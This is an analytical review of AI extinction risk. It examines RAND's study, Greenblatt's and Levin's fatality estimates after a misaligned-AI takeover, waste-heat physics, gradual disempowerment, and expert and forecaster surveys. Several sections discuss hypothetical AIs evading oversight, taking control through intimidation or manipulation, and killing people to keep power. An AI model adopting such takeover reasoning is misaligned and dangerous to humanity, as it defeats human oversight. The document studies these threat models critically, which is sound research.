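
Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, proposed giving individuals their own AI systems that are loyal to them. In a forum discussion, *Vitalik's response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo answered that in the scenario's race ending, nobody learns how to make AI loyal. So Buterin's proposal could change the outcome only in a world that had made more progress on alignment than the scenario's. Otherwise the defenders' AI systems might join the other side, as China's does in the story.

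### Objections to RAND's study

A month after the RAND report came out, the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that specializes in these risks, published a reply titled *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025). The group complained that RAND gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to nuclear war, disease and climate change. One commenter defended RAND's narrow scope as deliberate, and another asked the critics to name a method RAND had missed.

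RAND examined only three methods. That scope is reasonable for a study that relies on calculation, but Vermeer went beyond it when he wrote in Scientific American that it would be "very hard" for AI to get rid of us all. His claim also fits poorly with the finding on deliberate warming, which came close to refuting the team's own hypothesis.

The three findings differ in how well they would apply to a superintelligence. The nuclear war finding depends mainly on physical quantities, such as the number of warheads and the area of farmland. A smarter attacker would have the same warheads, at least until it built more. The outcome of an engineered disease depends on how well the attacker designs it and searches for survivors, and greater intelligence could help with both. RAND's estimate of what is feasible is therefore a better guide for nuclear war than for disease.

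The Observatory also took little comfort from RAND's view that a single nuclear winter would probably leave survivors. A commenter accused the Observatory of moving the goalposts, and on the question of extinction the commenter was right. But a war that killed five billion people would be a reason to keep AI away from nuclear weapons even if it posed no risk of extinction. In RAND's policy advice, Vermeer argues against halting AI development because people value its benefits and the catastrophe is highly uncertain. The likelihood of survivors doesn't settle that question either, because it would still be very important to prevent a disaster that left 800,000 people alive.

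The RAND team thought that an AI could not carry out the disease scenario until generally capable robots were common. The Observatory objected that an AI could hire people or trick them into doing the work. That is a good reply for the early stages, and RAND's own list includes the ability to persuade people to help. It is weaker for the final stage, because once nearly everyone is dead, an AI would have few people left to hire, and they would have every reason to refuse. It would still need someone or something to find the last communities and keep the electricity on. Human helpers might let an AI start sooner than RAND assumed, but it would still need robots to finish.

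Sienicki and Sienicki disagree that an AI must aim at extinction to cause it. Their central claim is that AI could cause a catastrophe without hostility or explicit intention to harm people. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins describe how this might lead to extinction: a highly capable AI could get around human oversight and alter the Earth's environment on a large scale for its own purposes, indifferent to whether people survived.

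Whether an AI would have to intend human extinction to cause it depends on the method. Nuclear war and disease leave scattered survivors, and it is hard to see how anyone would kill them all without trying to, so RAND's requirement of intent is sound for those methods. A change to the whole environment would reach people whether or not the AI meant to harm them. The RAND team ruled out accidental warming on the grounds that production on such a scale would have to be hidden from human observers. But an AI that had already taken control would not need to hide anything, so environmental change requires intent only while humans are able to intervene.

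The Observatory's most important objection is that RAND got the order wrong, because an AI could take control before it kills everyone. Conquerors rarely kill everyone to take over. In 1940 the Netherlands, a country of nine million people, surrendered after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150, or roughly one in every 8,000 inhabitants of the country. An AI might likewise gain control by showing overwhelming strength or by manipulating what people believe, and could then cause extinction by any means and over any length of time.

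If that is right, most of the obstacles RAND identified would shrink. An AI in control would already command the physical systems it needed, would have no one to hide from and could build robots before it harmed anybody. It could also stop people from isolating themselves, which was their main protection in the disease scenario. RAND's findings would then apply mostly to an AI that tried to kill everyone while humans still ran the world.

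However, the Rotterdam example supports only the first half of the argument. It shows that an attacker can win control without killing many people, but most of the Dutch population survived the occupation that followed. The Observatory says that extinction could follow a takeover "if desired", and its argument depends heavily on that condition. RAND could leave motive aside because it asked only what an AI could do. Anyone who argues that takeover leads to extinction also has to explain why an AI that had already won would want everyone dead, or would let them die.

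## Testing what happens to people after an AI takeover

Whether AI systems could take control of the world is a separate question from what would happen to people who could not take it back. The AIs might kill people to gain control, or kill them later to remove a possible threat. Even if the AIs had no interest in killing anyone, people might die because a growing machine economy had ruined the places where they live.

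In the 2025 *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, guesses that a takeover by misaligned AI would carry about a 25% chance of human extinction and would kill about 50% of people in expectation. The second figure is an average over all possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each one is. It would be 50% if half of humanity were certain to die, or if there were an even chance of everyone dying or nobody dying. Greenblatt describes the notes as low-effort and the topic as very speculative.

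He defines takeover as misaligned AIs seizing effectively all power, and extinction as every human dying within 300 years as a result. He counts people as dead if an AI changes them against their will into someone very different, but not if they agree to let it scan their brains and run them as computer programs, or "uploads". A future with only willing uploads would therefore not count as extinction, even though no human bodies would be left.

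| Cause of death | Effect short of extinction | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| The takeover itself, including killing to stay in power | Kills about 25% of people on average | 5% |
| Industrial expansion | 25% chance that a large share of people die | 15% |
| An active wish to kill or remake people | 8% chance that many people die | 4% |

The figures for the takeover itself apply only if industrial expansion does not kill everyone. Combining the three probabilities gives 15% + (0.85 × 5%) + 4%, or about 23%, which is close to Greenblatt's rounded total of 25%. He expects about 35% of people to die in the other 75% of cases, so the overall expected share of people who die is 0.25 + (0.75 × 0.35), or roughly half.

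He thinks an AI is unlikely to actively want to kill people. Humans feature heavily in AI training, so an AI could end up with strong preferences about what people should be like. But he expects that if it reflected on such a preference, it would probably end up caring about something less specific than the condition of living humans.

### Killing to win and killing to stay in power

An AI only slightly stronger than humanity would have the most to gain from killing people, because they could still threaten it with missiles, sabotage, or a rival AI built to stop it. In the forum discussion of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, one commenter argued that such an AI would do best to release a deadly virus as soon as robots could keep its hardware running, because everything after that would be simpler without human interference.

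Greenblatt replied that human coups usually kill only a small fraction of a country's people, and that avoiding bloodshed is often the best strategy for seizing power. Other commenters objected that coup leaders want a population to rule and foreign governments to trade with, while an AI might need neither. That objection is a good one, but Greenblatt's other argument, about timing, is stronger. In AI 2027's story, killing people at the end barely improved the AI's chances, because it had already won. At any earlier point, mass killing would have provoked a response, while the AI could grow stronger just by waiting. He concedes that the danger rises if there are many rogue AIs, since mass death may help at least one of them. Failed takeover attempts could also kill large numbers of people.

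In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gives a reason for an AI to kill people even after a complete victory. People who have just built one superintelligence could build another, he argues, and the new one might be a serious rival. Killing people seems easier to him than watching them forever while some try to evade surveillance.

Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI, disputed this in a comment under Soares's post. He thinks that even a moderately advanced civilization could reduce the chance of serious trouble from humans to below one in a billion using less than a trillionth of its resources. Another participant added that several superintelligent guards for every person would not use much energy compared with a human body.

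Both motives also weaken before everyone is dead. To build a rival superintelligence, people need chip factories, power stations and researchers, and a few thousand islanders have none of those. Greenblatt asked whether killing 90% of people would improve an AI's odds much more than killing 30%. The gain from killing the last 0.01% must be smaller still. An AI with plenty of drones might hunt down the survivors anyway, because the effort would also be small, but it would have little reason to. This explains why, in Greenblatt's figures, the takeover itself kills a quarter of humanity on average but has only a 5% chance of killing everyone.

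### Heat from a growing machine economy

More than half of the extinction risk that Greenblatt estimates comes from industrial expansion. AIs that held all the power and cared nothing for people would presumably build factories, power plants and spacecraft as fast as they could. People might die because the AIs boiled the oceans, consumed the living world for energy and materials, or took the planet apart. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that "we tend to die as a side effect" if AIs don't care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends.

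Boiling the oceans may sound like a figure of speech, but the physics is simple. Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, worked out what happens to an Earth-like planet whose inhabitants keep using more of it. Humanity used 1.8 × 10⁵ terawatt-hours in 2022, which is an average power of about 2 × 10¹³ watts. Spread over the Earth's surface of 5.1 × 10¹⁴ square meters, that comes to

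2 × 10¹³ ÷ 5.1 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 0.039 watts per square meter.

The greenhouse gases that people have added to the air trap about 2.7 watts per square meter, nearly 70 times as much as today's waste heat adds, so waste heat hardly affects the global climate now. Six doublings would multiply it by 64, to about 2.5 watts per square meter, nearly as much as those gases trap.

Between twelve and thirteen doublings of human energy use, machines would be heating the planet as much as the Sun does. About 1,361 watts per square meter of sunlight reach the top of the atmosphere. Averaging over the whole globe divides that by four, and the planet reflects about 30% of the result, so the Earth absorbs roughly 238 watts per square meter. Twelve doublings would produce 161 watts per square meter, and thirteen would produce 321.

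A hotter surface gives off more heat, in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature, and it warms until the outflow matches the inflow. In Balbi and Lingam's model the warming is

ΔT = T₀ × [(1 + Q/238)^(1/4) − 1],

where Q is the waste heat in watts per square meter and T₀ is the starting temperature, about 288 kelvin (15°C) for the Earth. Putting in the numbers gives:

| Doublings of energy use | Waste heat (watts per square meter) | Warming |
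|---|---|---|
| 0 (2022) | 0.04 | 0.01°C |
| 6 | 2.5 | 0.8°C |
| 9 | 20 | 6°C |
| 10 | 40 | 11°C |
| 12 | 161 | 40°C |
| 13 | 321 | 69°C |

These temperatures are probably too low. The model keeps the atmosphere and clouds fixed, but warmer air holds more water vapor, which traps more heat. Balbi and Lingam checked one case against climate simulations, and their formula gave 0.36°C, while the simulations gave 0.44 to 0.54°C. At the bottom of the table the gap would be much larger, and the planet would eventually lose its liquid water.

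How long this takes depends on the growth rate. At 1% a year, energy use doubles about every 70 years, so twelve and a half doublings take almost nine centuries. That fits Balbi and Lingam's result that a planet whose energy use grows at this rate could become uninhabitable within about 1,000 years. If a robot economy doubled every year, it would reach that point in about 13 years.

This is the clearest example of how AI might cause human extinction unintentionally. Like the deliberate warming the RAND team considered, it would reach even isolated people, but it could happen without any AI aiming to kill them.

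The calculation doesn't show that any of this would happen. Energy from sources such as fossil fuels or nuclear reactions adds all of its heat to the planet's total, because it would otherwise have stayed locked up. But most of the sunlight that falls on a solar panel would have warmed the Earth anyway, so in Balbi and Lingam's formula even perfectly black panels add only about 0.3 watts of heat for each watt they absorb. The AIs could also move their heavy industry into space, and would have a reason to if they cared at all about keeping the Earth livable and the move didn't take too many resources.

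### What it would cost to spare people

Soares argues that an AI with no concern for people would have no reason to choose between the Earth and the rest of the solar system, since it could use both. If it built collectors around the Sun to capture all the light, the Earth would freeze even if the AI did nothing to it directly. He compares people to horses, whose numbers collapsed when cars arrived. The horses that remain are alive largely because some people enjoy having them around.

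Christiano accepts that a wholly indifferent AI might kill everyone for resources, but he estimates that it would gain only between a billionth and a trillionth of what it could eventually have. The gain is so small because the main effect of sparing people would be to delay the AI. An AI that wants as much of the universe as possible loses some distant galaxies for every year it waits, because the expansion of the universe carries them out of reach. But that process takes billions of years, so one year makes almost no difference, and Christiano thinks keeping the Earth livable would slow an AI by closer to a month than a year.

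Greenblatt reaches a similar figure. An AI could build at full speed until it could make shelters, move people into them, and then continue building. He expects making the shelters and moving people to take less than a month, and very likely less than a year. Preserving the Earth would take more resources, but probably still less than a billionth of the total.

When keeping people alive would take so little, even a slight preference for doing so could decide the outcome. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, as Christiano notes, and people spend far more on protecting the environment or respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He thinks most minds have similarly messy preferences, and that nobody can be confident an AI wouldn't care at all about the civilization that made it.

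An AI might also keep people alive for trade, if it expected to meet aliens who cared about them. A stranger version is "acausal trade", in which two parties who can never communicate each do what the other would want because each can predict the other's behavior. In the discussion of his notes, Greenblatt guessed that both kinds of trade together account for about 60% of his hope that AIs would spare people, and kindness for the rest. Nobody has any evidence about what aliens would want in a trade, so the possibility is a weak basis for a probability estimate, although it can't be ruled out.

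Soares replied that he had meant only to explain why a completely indifferent AI would kill us. He also thinks that making a superintelligence care about us even slightly is almost as hard as the whole alignment problem. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Eliezer Yudkowsky argue that a small preference for people would not stay separate from everything else the AI wanted. People who love nature might still remove its parasites if they could, and an AI that liked people might want to alter them too. It might also turn everyone into software, or grant every human wish until somebody wished for humanity to be destroyed.

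Only one of those examples clearly ends in extinction. Yudkowsky and Soares make a strong case that an AI that cared only slightly about people would not give them a good future, and they think even a small habitat full of happy humans is unlikely. But people survive in many of their examples.

One of Greenblatt's commenters objected that a billionth of the reachable universe could still be an entire galaxy. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of the fruit budget on apples. An AI might likewise prefer a world with humans to the same world without them, but still choose an extra galaxy over keeping humans alive. Greenblatt answered that he meant a different kind of caring, in which the AI would give up a tiny share of its resources however much that share could get it. He added that even people who try to maximize the total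 good probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy.

Humans do seem to care in that way, but they are the only example anyone has, and the commenter doubted that AI systems shaped by a different kind of training would resemble them. Neither side can test this, because nobody has observed a superintelligence deciding what to do with a weaker species.

Greenblatt gives an 85% chance that AIs would have at least a small motive to keep people alive. If they did, he sees a 20% chance that the motive would fail to save people, which leaves about a 70% chance (0.85 × 0.80) that the motive exists and is enough. It might fail because the AI was too impatient to accept a delay, because it never got around to such a low priority, or because several AIs were racing each other. After adjusting for AIs that care a great deal and for AIs that don't want to expand quickly, he arrives at the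 25% chance that industry kills a large share of humanity and the 15% chance that it kills everyone.

Christiano thinks rivalry among AIs is the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover. If the AIs delayed a few days to spare people, they would lose almost nothing as a group, but one of them could lose most of its share if a competitor didn't wait. Soares doesn't expect long fights of this kind, because he thinks a single AI would probably pull ahead too fast. The small loss from sparing people is therefore most reassuring if one AI is firmly in charge.

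Greenblatt has changed his estimates several times. In a comment under Soares's post, he gave a 50% chance that a takeover would kill more than 99% of people, and a two-thirds chance that, if it did, it would kill everyone. Together these imply a 33% chance of extinction. He later lowered the 50% to about 20%. The estimate in the notes is 25% for extinction. In a comment after the notes came out, he raised the chance of something like extinction from industrial expansion alone from 15% to about 25%, which would bring the total back to about a third if his other figures stayed the same. No experiment prompted any of these changes. A range from 15% to 35% describes his view better than any one number.

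### Few deaths or almost everyone

John Clark Levin, who generally admires Greenblatt's work, thinks these estimates give too much weight to outcomes in the middle. He expects either relatively few deaths or near-total extermination.

Part of his reasoning is that people would fight back. He finds it hard to imagine billions of people waiting quietly while the oceans heated up. Either they would stop the AI before it gained a decisive advantage, or it would exterminate them to end the resistance. An AI would need an oddly precise amount of concern for human life to avoid bloodshed while seizing power and then let billions die as a by-product.

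Levin also argues that defenses tend to hold and then fail all at once. Hospitals keep deaths down in a pandemic until they are overwhelmed, and an army can protect civilians from a genocidal enemy until the army loses. He compares the distribution of outcomes to that of airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, though about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. He doubts that a rogue AI would calmly weigh what sheltering people would require against the value of distant galaxies, since today's models tend to defy people when the models are behaving irrationally.

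His figures for superintelligence as a whole, including futures in which it never takes over, are:

- a 63% chance that it kills less than 1% of people;
- an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99%;
- a 29% chance of extinction, or of a tiny remnant living in something like a zoo.

If there is a takeover, he expects about 89% of people to die, compared with Greenblatt's 50%. He doesn't show his calculation, but the figure follows if takeover accounts for all the futures in which more than 1% of people die and the middle group loses half of humanity on average: (0.29 + 0.08 × 0.5) ÷ 0.37 = 0.89. On those assumptions, a takeover has a 78% chance (0.29 ÷ 0.37) of ending in extinction or a zoo.

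Levin's figure is far from Greenblatt's 25% partly because the two measure different things. Levin's includes the zoo, in which people survive. The reading also leaves out takeovers that kill hardly anyone, which Greenblatt counts and which lower his average.

The argument about resistance is most convincing for an AI that is only somewhat stronger than its opponents. If AIs held effectively all power, as Greenblatt assumes, they could probably move unwilling people into shelters with little extra effort. The airliner comparison also leaves out the AI's choice between killing everyone and keeping a few thousand people in a zoo, because nobody in a crash decides whether to save the last passengers.

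### Displacement without a struggle

AI could also end up in control without seizing it. In Critch and Tsimerman's story of unintentional omnicide, companies begin by letting AI handle their correspondence. Robots become common, then popular, and some countries give them legal rights. AI politicians do the job better than human ones. By the early 2030s, robots are the main producers and consumers in the world economy, and people have little money and few votes.

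The main cause of death is starvation. In one region after another, covering farmland with solar panels and other equipment for machines becomes more profitable than growing crops. The panels would warm the planet much less than nuclear power on the same scale, but they take up land. People protest, and the machines kill those who turn violent. Within a few years after commercial farming ends, most of the remaining humans have died of starvation or other effects of the machine economy.

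"Most of the remaining humans" still leaves some. A family that grows its own food can survive when commercial farming becomes unprofitable, unless somebody takes its land, and the story doesn't show the machines reaching every mountain valley and fishing village. It also doesn't explain why the robots, which pledge their earnings to charity early on, don't extend that charity to feeding people.

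*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives a fuller account of how people could lose their influence. It argues that economies and governments serve people reasonably well because they need people. Workers receive about 60% of American income, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. States need taxpayers and soldiers, and historically those that failed to meet basic human needs tended to collapse. If AI did the work and paid the taxes, much of the pressure to serve people would disappear. A company that insisted on human oversight would lose business to one that didn't. Companies that grew rich from AI would use their money to influence laws and public opinion, which would make the change harder to reverse.

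Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In "relative disempowerment", people may be richer than today, but they control a shrinking share of a much larger economy. In "absolute disempowerment", they struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, or because the economy stops maintaining the supply chains that keep people alive.

Relative disempowerment kills nobody, but absolute disempowerment could kill a great many people. Kulveit and colleagues say only that the process "could plausibly lead to human extinction or similar outcomes", and they don't show how it would affect people who already buy very little.

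Waste heat could supply the missing step. If competition kept the machine economy growing and nobody had the power to restrain it, the heat would eventually reach self-sufficient villages as well. The AIs as a group could spare people by giving up very little, but that would hardly matter, because any AI that gave up resources alone would lose ground to the others. Kulveit and colleagues don't make this argument, and it requires growth to continue on Earth for many more doublings instead of moving into space.

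People might also resist. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) criticizes gradual scenarios for including only the feedback that makes matters worse. Jedlička argues that societies notice what is happening to them and organize against it. He expects that anticipation of very advanced AI could cause a major social upheaval before the technology arrives. Kulveit and colleagues do consider political and cultural resistance, but they think economic pressure would wear it down.

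Jedlička's criticism makes a slow, peaceful slide into extinction less plausible. Resistance could prevent extinction if it came early enough, but if it came too late it could lead to the kind of war that Levin describes. If the machines then exterminated the rebels, the extinction would be intentional under Critch and Tsimerman's taxonomy, even though it began without any intent to kill.

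## Collecting estimates from researchers and forecasters

Greenblatt and Levin each worked alone on what would follow a takeover. Other researchers have gathered estimates from hundreds or thousands of people by surveying AI researchers, running tournaments that reward good forecasts, or posting questions on websites where anyone can make a prediction. Pooling many answers reduces the effect of any one person's quirks. But most of these projects produce a single estimate of the risk from AI as a whole. Few of the researchers asked how the catastrophe would happen, and fewer still counted only outcomes in which every human dies.

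### Surveys of AI researchers

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In the 2023 round, which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues describe in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues took part. The team randomly gave each of them one of three questions. The outcome was always human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, but the cause and the time limit varied:

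| Cause and time limit | Median answer | Share answering at least 10% |
|---|---|---|
| AI advances, at any time | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI, at any time | 10% | 51% |
| AI advances, within 100 years | 5% | 41% |

Losing control of AI is only one of the ways in which AI advances could lead to this outcome, so its probability should be no higher than the probability for AI advances in general. Yet the median answer was twice as high. Each person saw only one version of the question, so no individual gave contradictory answers. The doubling also overstates the difference between the two groups. People like round numbers, so the median can rise from 5% to 10% when the share answering at least 10% rises only from 47% to 51%. Even so, the answers should have been lower when the question named a more specific cause, and they were not.

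Answers about timing were even less consistent. The respondents gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2047, but didn't give them the same chance of outperforming humans in every occupation until 2116. An occupation is little more than a set of tasks, so these dates should be close together.

In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, from October 2025, Grace addresses the suspicion that worried researchers were more willing to take part and so raised the estimates. About 15% of the people her team contacted responded, and the invitation didn't mention risk. Respondents who had hardly thought about smarter-than-human machines gave the same 5% median as everyone else. But she concedes that, judging by some written comments, literal extinction may account for only a small part of the 5%. The 2024 results were still unpublished when she wrote.

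Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he complained that the question asked about extinction "without specifying by which mechanism" it would happen.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The tournament's 169 participants were either experts on a particular risk or "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly about near-term politics and economics. They worked in teams, wrote down their arguments and revised their estimates after reading other people's.

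One question was whether AI would cause human extinction, or reduce the population below 5,000, by 2100. Hadshar's account, written with the institute, gives median estimates of 3% for AI experts and 0.38% for superforecasters. After months of discussion, the experts' median was about eight times the superforecasters'.

Some of the gap came from doubt that very powerful AI would arrive. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to suppose that by 2070 AI could cheaply replace human labor. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median estimate rose from 0.225% to 1% and the experts' from 2% to 6%, so a sixfold gap remained under that assumption.

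Rewarding accuracy is difficult when the answer won't be known until 2100, and nobody could collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction. The institute therefore rewarded participants for predicting each other's answers. Those who did this best also gave lower probabilities of extinction. But superforecasters earned their higher scores mainly by predicting other superforecasters, a small group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together, so their scores are weak evidence that they are right about AI.

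Some of the tournament's shorter-term questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by then, and experts 8.6%. Across all 38 resolved questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate, and a person's accuracy had no clear relationship to their views on extinction. The results so far are a reason to distrust the superforecasters' expectations of slow progress, but they don't show which group is right about what powerful AI would do.

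The Forecasting Research Institute also brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk, to try to find out why. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, more than 160 times the skeptics' 0.12%.

### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now questions a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers a survey from May and June 2026, in which the AI question was about a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median expert gives this a 2% chance by 2100 if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and a 10% chance if AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work by 2030.

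AI experts in the 2022 tournament put the probability of a catastrophe of the same size at 12%. They were a different group, and their question didn't specify how fast AI would improve, so we can't conclude that experts have become less worried since then. The answers to the 2026 question also can't be used as estimates of the probability of extinction, since a catastrophe that killed 10% of people would leave more than seven billion alive.

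Anyone can make predictions on the forecasting site Metaculus. In October 2025, the forecast was 2% that humans would be extinct five years after AI reaches roughly human level across the board (will_aldred, 2024). It was also 2% that AI would reduce the population below 5,000 before 2100. A month later, on a question that jzima (2017) opened, the forecast for human extinction from any cause by 2100 was only 1%. The two forecasts for 2100 are consistent only if an AI that reduced humanity to a few thousand people would leave survivors at least half the time. More likely, different people answered the two questions. Forecasters also have little reason to enter a high probability of extinction, because they can lose points if humanity survives but would not be alive to gain any if it didn't.

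Public statements by individual researchers attract the most attention but are usually the least specific. For example, a researcher might warn of a high risk of AI takeover within three years. That warning would give a date but no probability, and a takeover might not lead to extinction. Suppose, for illustration, that "high" means 30%. Greenblatt's estimate of a 25% chance of extinction after a takeover would then imply a 7.5% chance of extinction, and the last deaths could come as much as 300 years later. Levin's figures would imply about 23%, but that covers either extinction or the survival of only a tiny remnant in a zoo. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% is easier to use because he named both the outcome and the period.

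### Asking researchers which pathway

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, came much closer to the question that a ranking needs. In August 2020 they wrote to 135 researchers at leading AI safety and governance organizations, and 75 responded. The researchers were to assume that AI had already caused an existential catastrophe and then estimate the probability of each of these explanations:

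- A single AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes capable of dominating the world. (The survey called this "Superintelligence", after Bostrom's book.)
- Training accidentally produces several AIs that seek influence, and once they are capable enough, people die out or lose all influence permanently.
- AIs pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and humanity permanently loses some of its influence.
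- Developments in AI lead to a catastrophic war between humans, or make one worse.
- Someone deliberately misuses AI, outside a war of that kind.
- Something else happens.

The median was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five described scenarios and 20% for "other scenarios", which included dangers that respondents could describe themselves. Taken at face value, these medians rank "other scenarios" first and the five described scenarios about equally.

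Medians are a poor basis for a ranking because they don't have to add up to 100%. If three researchers were each certain of a different pathway, every pathway would get one answer of 100% and two of zero. Its median would then be zero, even though each researcher's answers add up to 100%. In the actual survey, the six medians add up to somewhere between 70% and 82.5%. The means are 15% to 18% for each described scenario and 25% for the rest, so their total is closer, at slightly more than 100%.

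Misaligned AI leads the list easily if the list combines its three scenarios into one entry, but "other" leads if the list keeps them separate. The separate medians for the three scenarios add up to between 30% and 37.5%. When Clarke and colleagues added each person's three answers before taking the median, the result was 50%.

The researchers also disagreed more than the medians show. For every scenario, at least one researcher gave a probability of 70% or more, while 64% of the researchers gave 10% or less to at least three scenarios. Half of the answers for "Superintelligence" were between 5% and 20%. With only 75 people and answers spread this widely, the 2.5-point gap between the highest and lowest medians could easily be due to chance. The researchers themselves reported low confidence in their answers, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 (answers picked at random) to 6 (as certain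 as the odds for a fair die).

Another limitation is that the outcome was broader than extinction. It included futures in which people survive but fall permanently and drastically short of what they could have achieved. In the LessWrong discussion of *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, one commenter pointed out that the definition also covered a nuclear war that happened because nobody had built an AI capable of preventing it. Clarke replied that the team had meant to include such cases but should have told respondents so. Another commenter objected to combining the risks of too much AI with the risks of too little.

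The survey also sorts catastrophes by who or what is responsible, so it can't show how people would die, and the answers predate ChatGPT. By 2020, 69% of respondents had already lowered their estimate for "Superintelligence" since entering the field, so their views may well have changed again.

### Estimates sorted by cause

The 2022 tournament provides a different kind of evidence about pathways, because superforecasters estimated the chance of both a catastrophe and near-total extinction from several causes. Dividing one by the other gives a rough idea of how often they expected a catastrophe to go all the way:

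| Cause | More than 10% of people die within five years | Fewer than 5,000 people left | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% | 1.9% |
| Engineered disease | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1.3% |
| Natural disease | 1% | 0.0018% | 0.2% |

All the figures are medians for the period up to 2100, and those for disease come from a separate survey after the tournament. Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but AI was about five times as likely to cause extinction. This fits the physical evidence that nuclear war and disease tend to leave survivors. The AI experts were far more worried overall, but the ratio of their extinction estimate for AI to their catastrophe estimate was similar to the superforecasters', at 25% (3% divided by 12%).

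This table doesn't show how AI would kill people, because nobody had to divide the 0.38% among possible methods. It is also unclear where in the table an engineered disease released by an AI would belong. The teams did discuss several methods, including biological weapons, nuclear weapons, tiny robots and attacks on supply chains. Skeptics pointed out that an AI would have to reach remote communities.

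Metaculus has a similar series of questions, covering nuclear war, disease, climate change, AI and nanotechnology. Tamay (2021), who set them up, explains in *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* that he counted an event as near-extinction if it reduced the population by at least 95% within 25 years. With eight billion people, that could leave 400 million alive. In October 2025, forecasters gave a 26% chance that an AI catastrophe, if one happened, would be this severe. On another question, they gave a 22% chance that humanity would die out within 20 years of falling below 400 million. Multiplying the two gives about a 6% chance that an AI catastrophe would lead to extinction, so most of the 26% may come from futures in which some people survive. However, the 22% applies to a collapse from any cause, and would be too low if an AI kept hunting the survivors.

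The likely causes of smaller AI disasters can be a misleading guide to the causes of extinction. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked its 2026 panel what would cause an AI disaster with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, the most common answers were critical infrastructure errors and cyberattacks. Military systems came next, and deliberate use of AI as a weapon was further down, alongside transport accidents. That order is sensible for disasters of that size, but a faulty power grid, which could easily kill 50 people, is very unlikely to kill everyone.

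*New paper prioritizing risks from AI* describes a study in which 272 experts rated 24 risks. They gave 18 of them more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if current practices continue. A million deaths or $100 billion in losses would count as a catastrophe. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, the experts rated the risks anonymously in three rounds in late 2025 and could revise their answers after reading each other's reasoning, which reduces the pressure to conform. The ratings can't be shares of one outcome, because 18 shares of more than 10% would add up to over 180%.

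*If AI wipes out humanity*, a copy of a 2026 prediction market question from the site Manifold, asks which organization's AI would be responsible, rather than how it would cause extinction. If a person uses an AI to kill everyone, the organization that built the AI is held responsible. If several systems were necessary, all of their makers are. A trader could therefore choose the right organization without knowing what its AI would do.

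### Wording, overlap and shared mistakes

The way a question is asked can change estimates by far more than the differences used to rank pathways. Grace discusses an experiment in which people saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, before answering in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction were nearly a million times lower than answers given in percentages. Grace doubts that the 5% in her own surveys is an accident of format, because someone who meant 0.0001% would probably have entered 0% or 1%. This is a reasonable argument against an error that large, but it doesn't rule out a smaller one, such as an answer of 5% that should have been 2%.

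Predictions of what forecasters will say can also be mistaken for predictions of events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* gave a 23% "chance" of one scenario for AI progress. Readers pointed out that this was a prediction of what panelists would say, and the institute corrected it. Even if 23% of a panel believe something, its probability may not be 23%.

A persuasive speaker can also quickly change people's estimates, especially those of newcomers to the subject. At a Harvard event in March 2026, 89 people answered the same question before and after hearing Soares argue that superintelligence would kill everyone and then take questions for about 45 minutes. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, their median estimate for extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. The survey exaggerated the jump by offering ranges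 instead of exact numbers, and the mean rose by only about six points. Among those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it. The audience had chosen to attend, so their estimates don't represent the public's.

Different entries on a list may also share a cause. If 18 risks each have a 10% chance and are independent, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%, but it is only 10% if all 18 describe the same failure. When the forecasting group Samotsvety (2024) estimated possible precursors of existential catastrophe, one member had a related problem deciding whether to count a war caused by AI under war or under AI.

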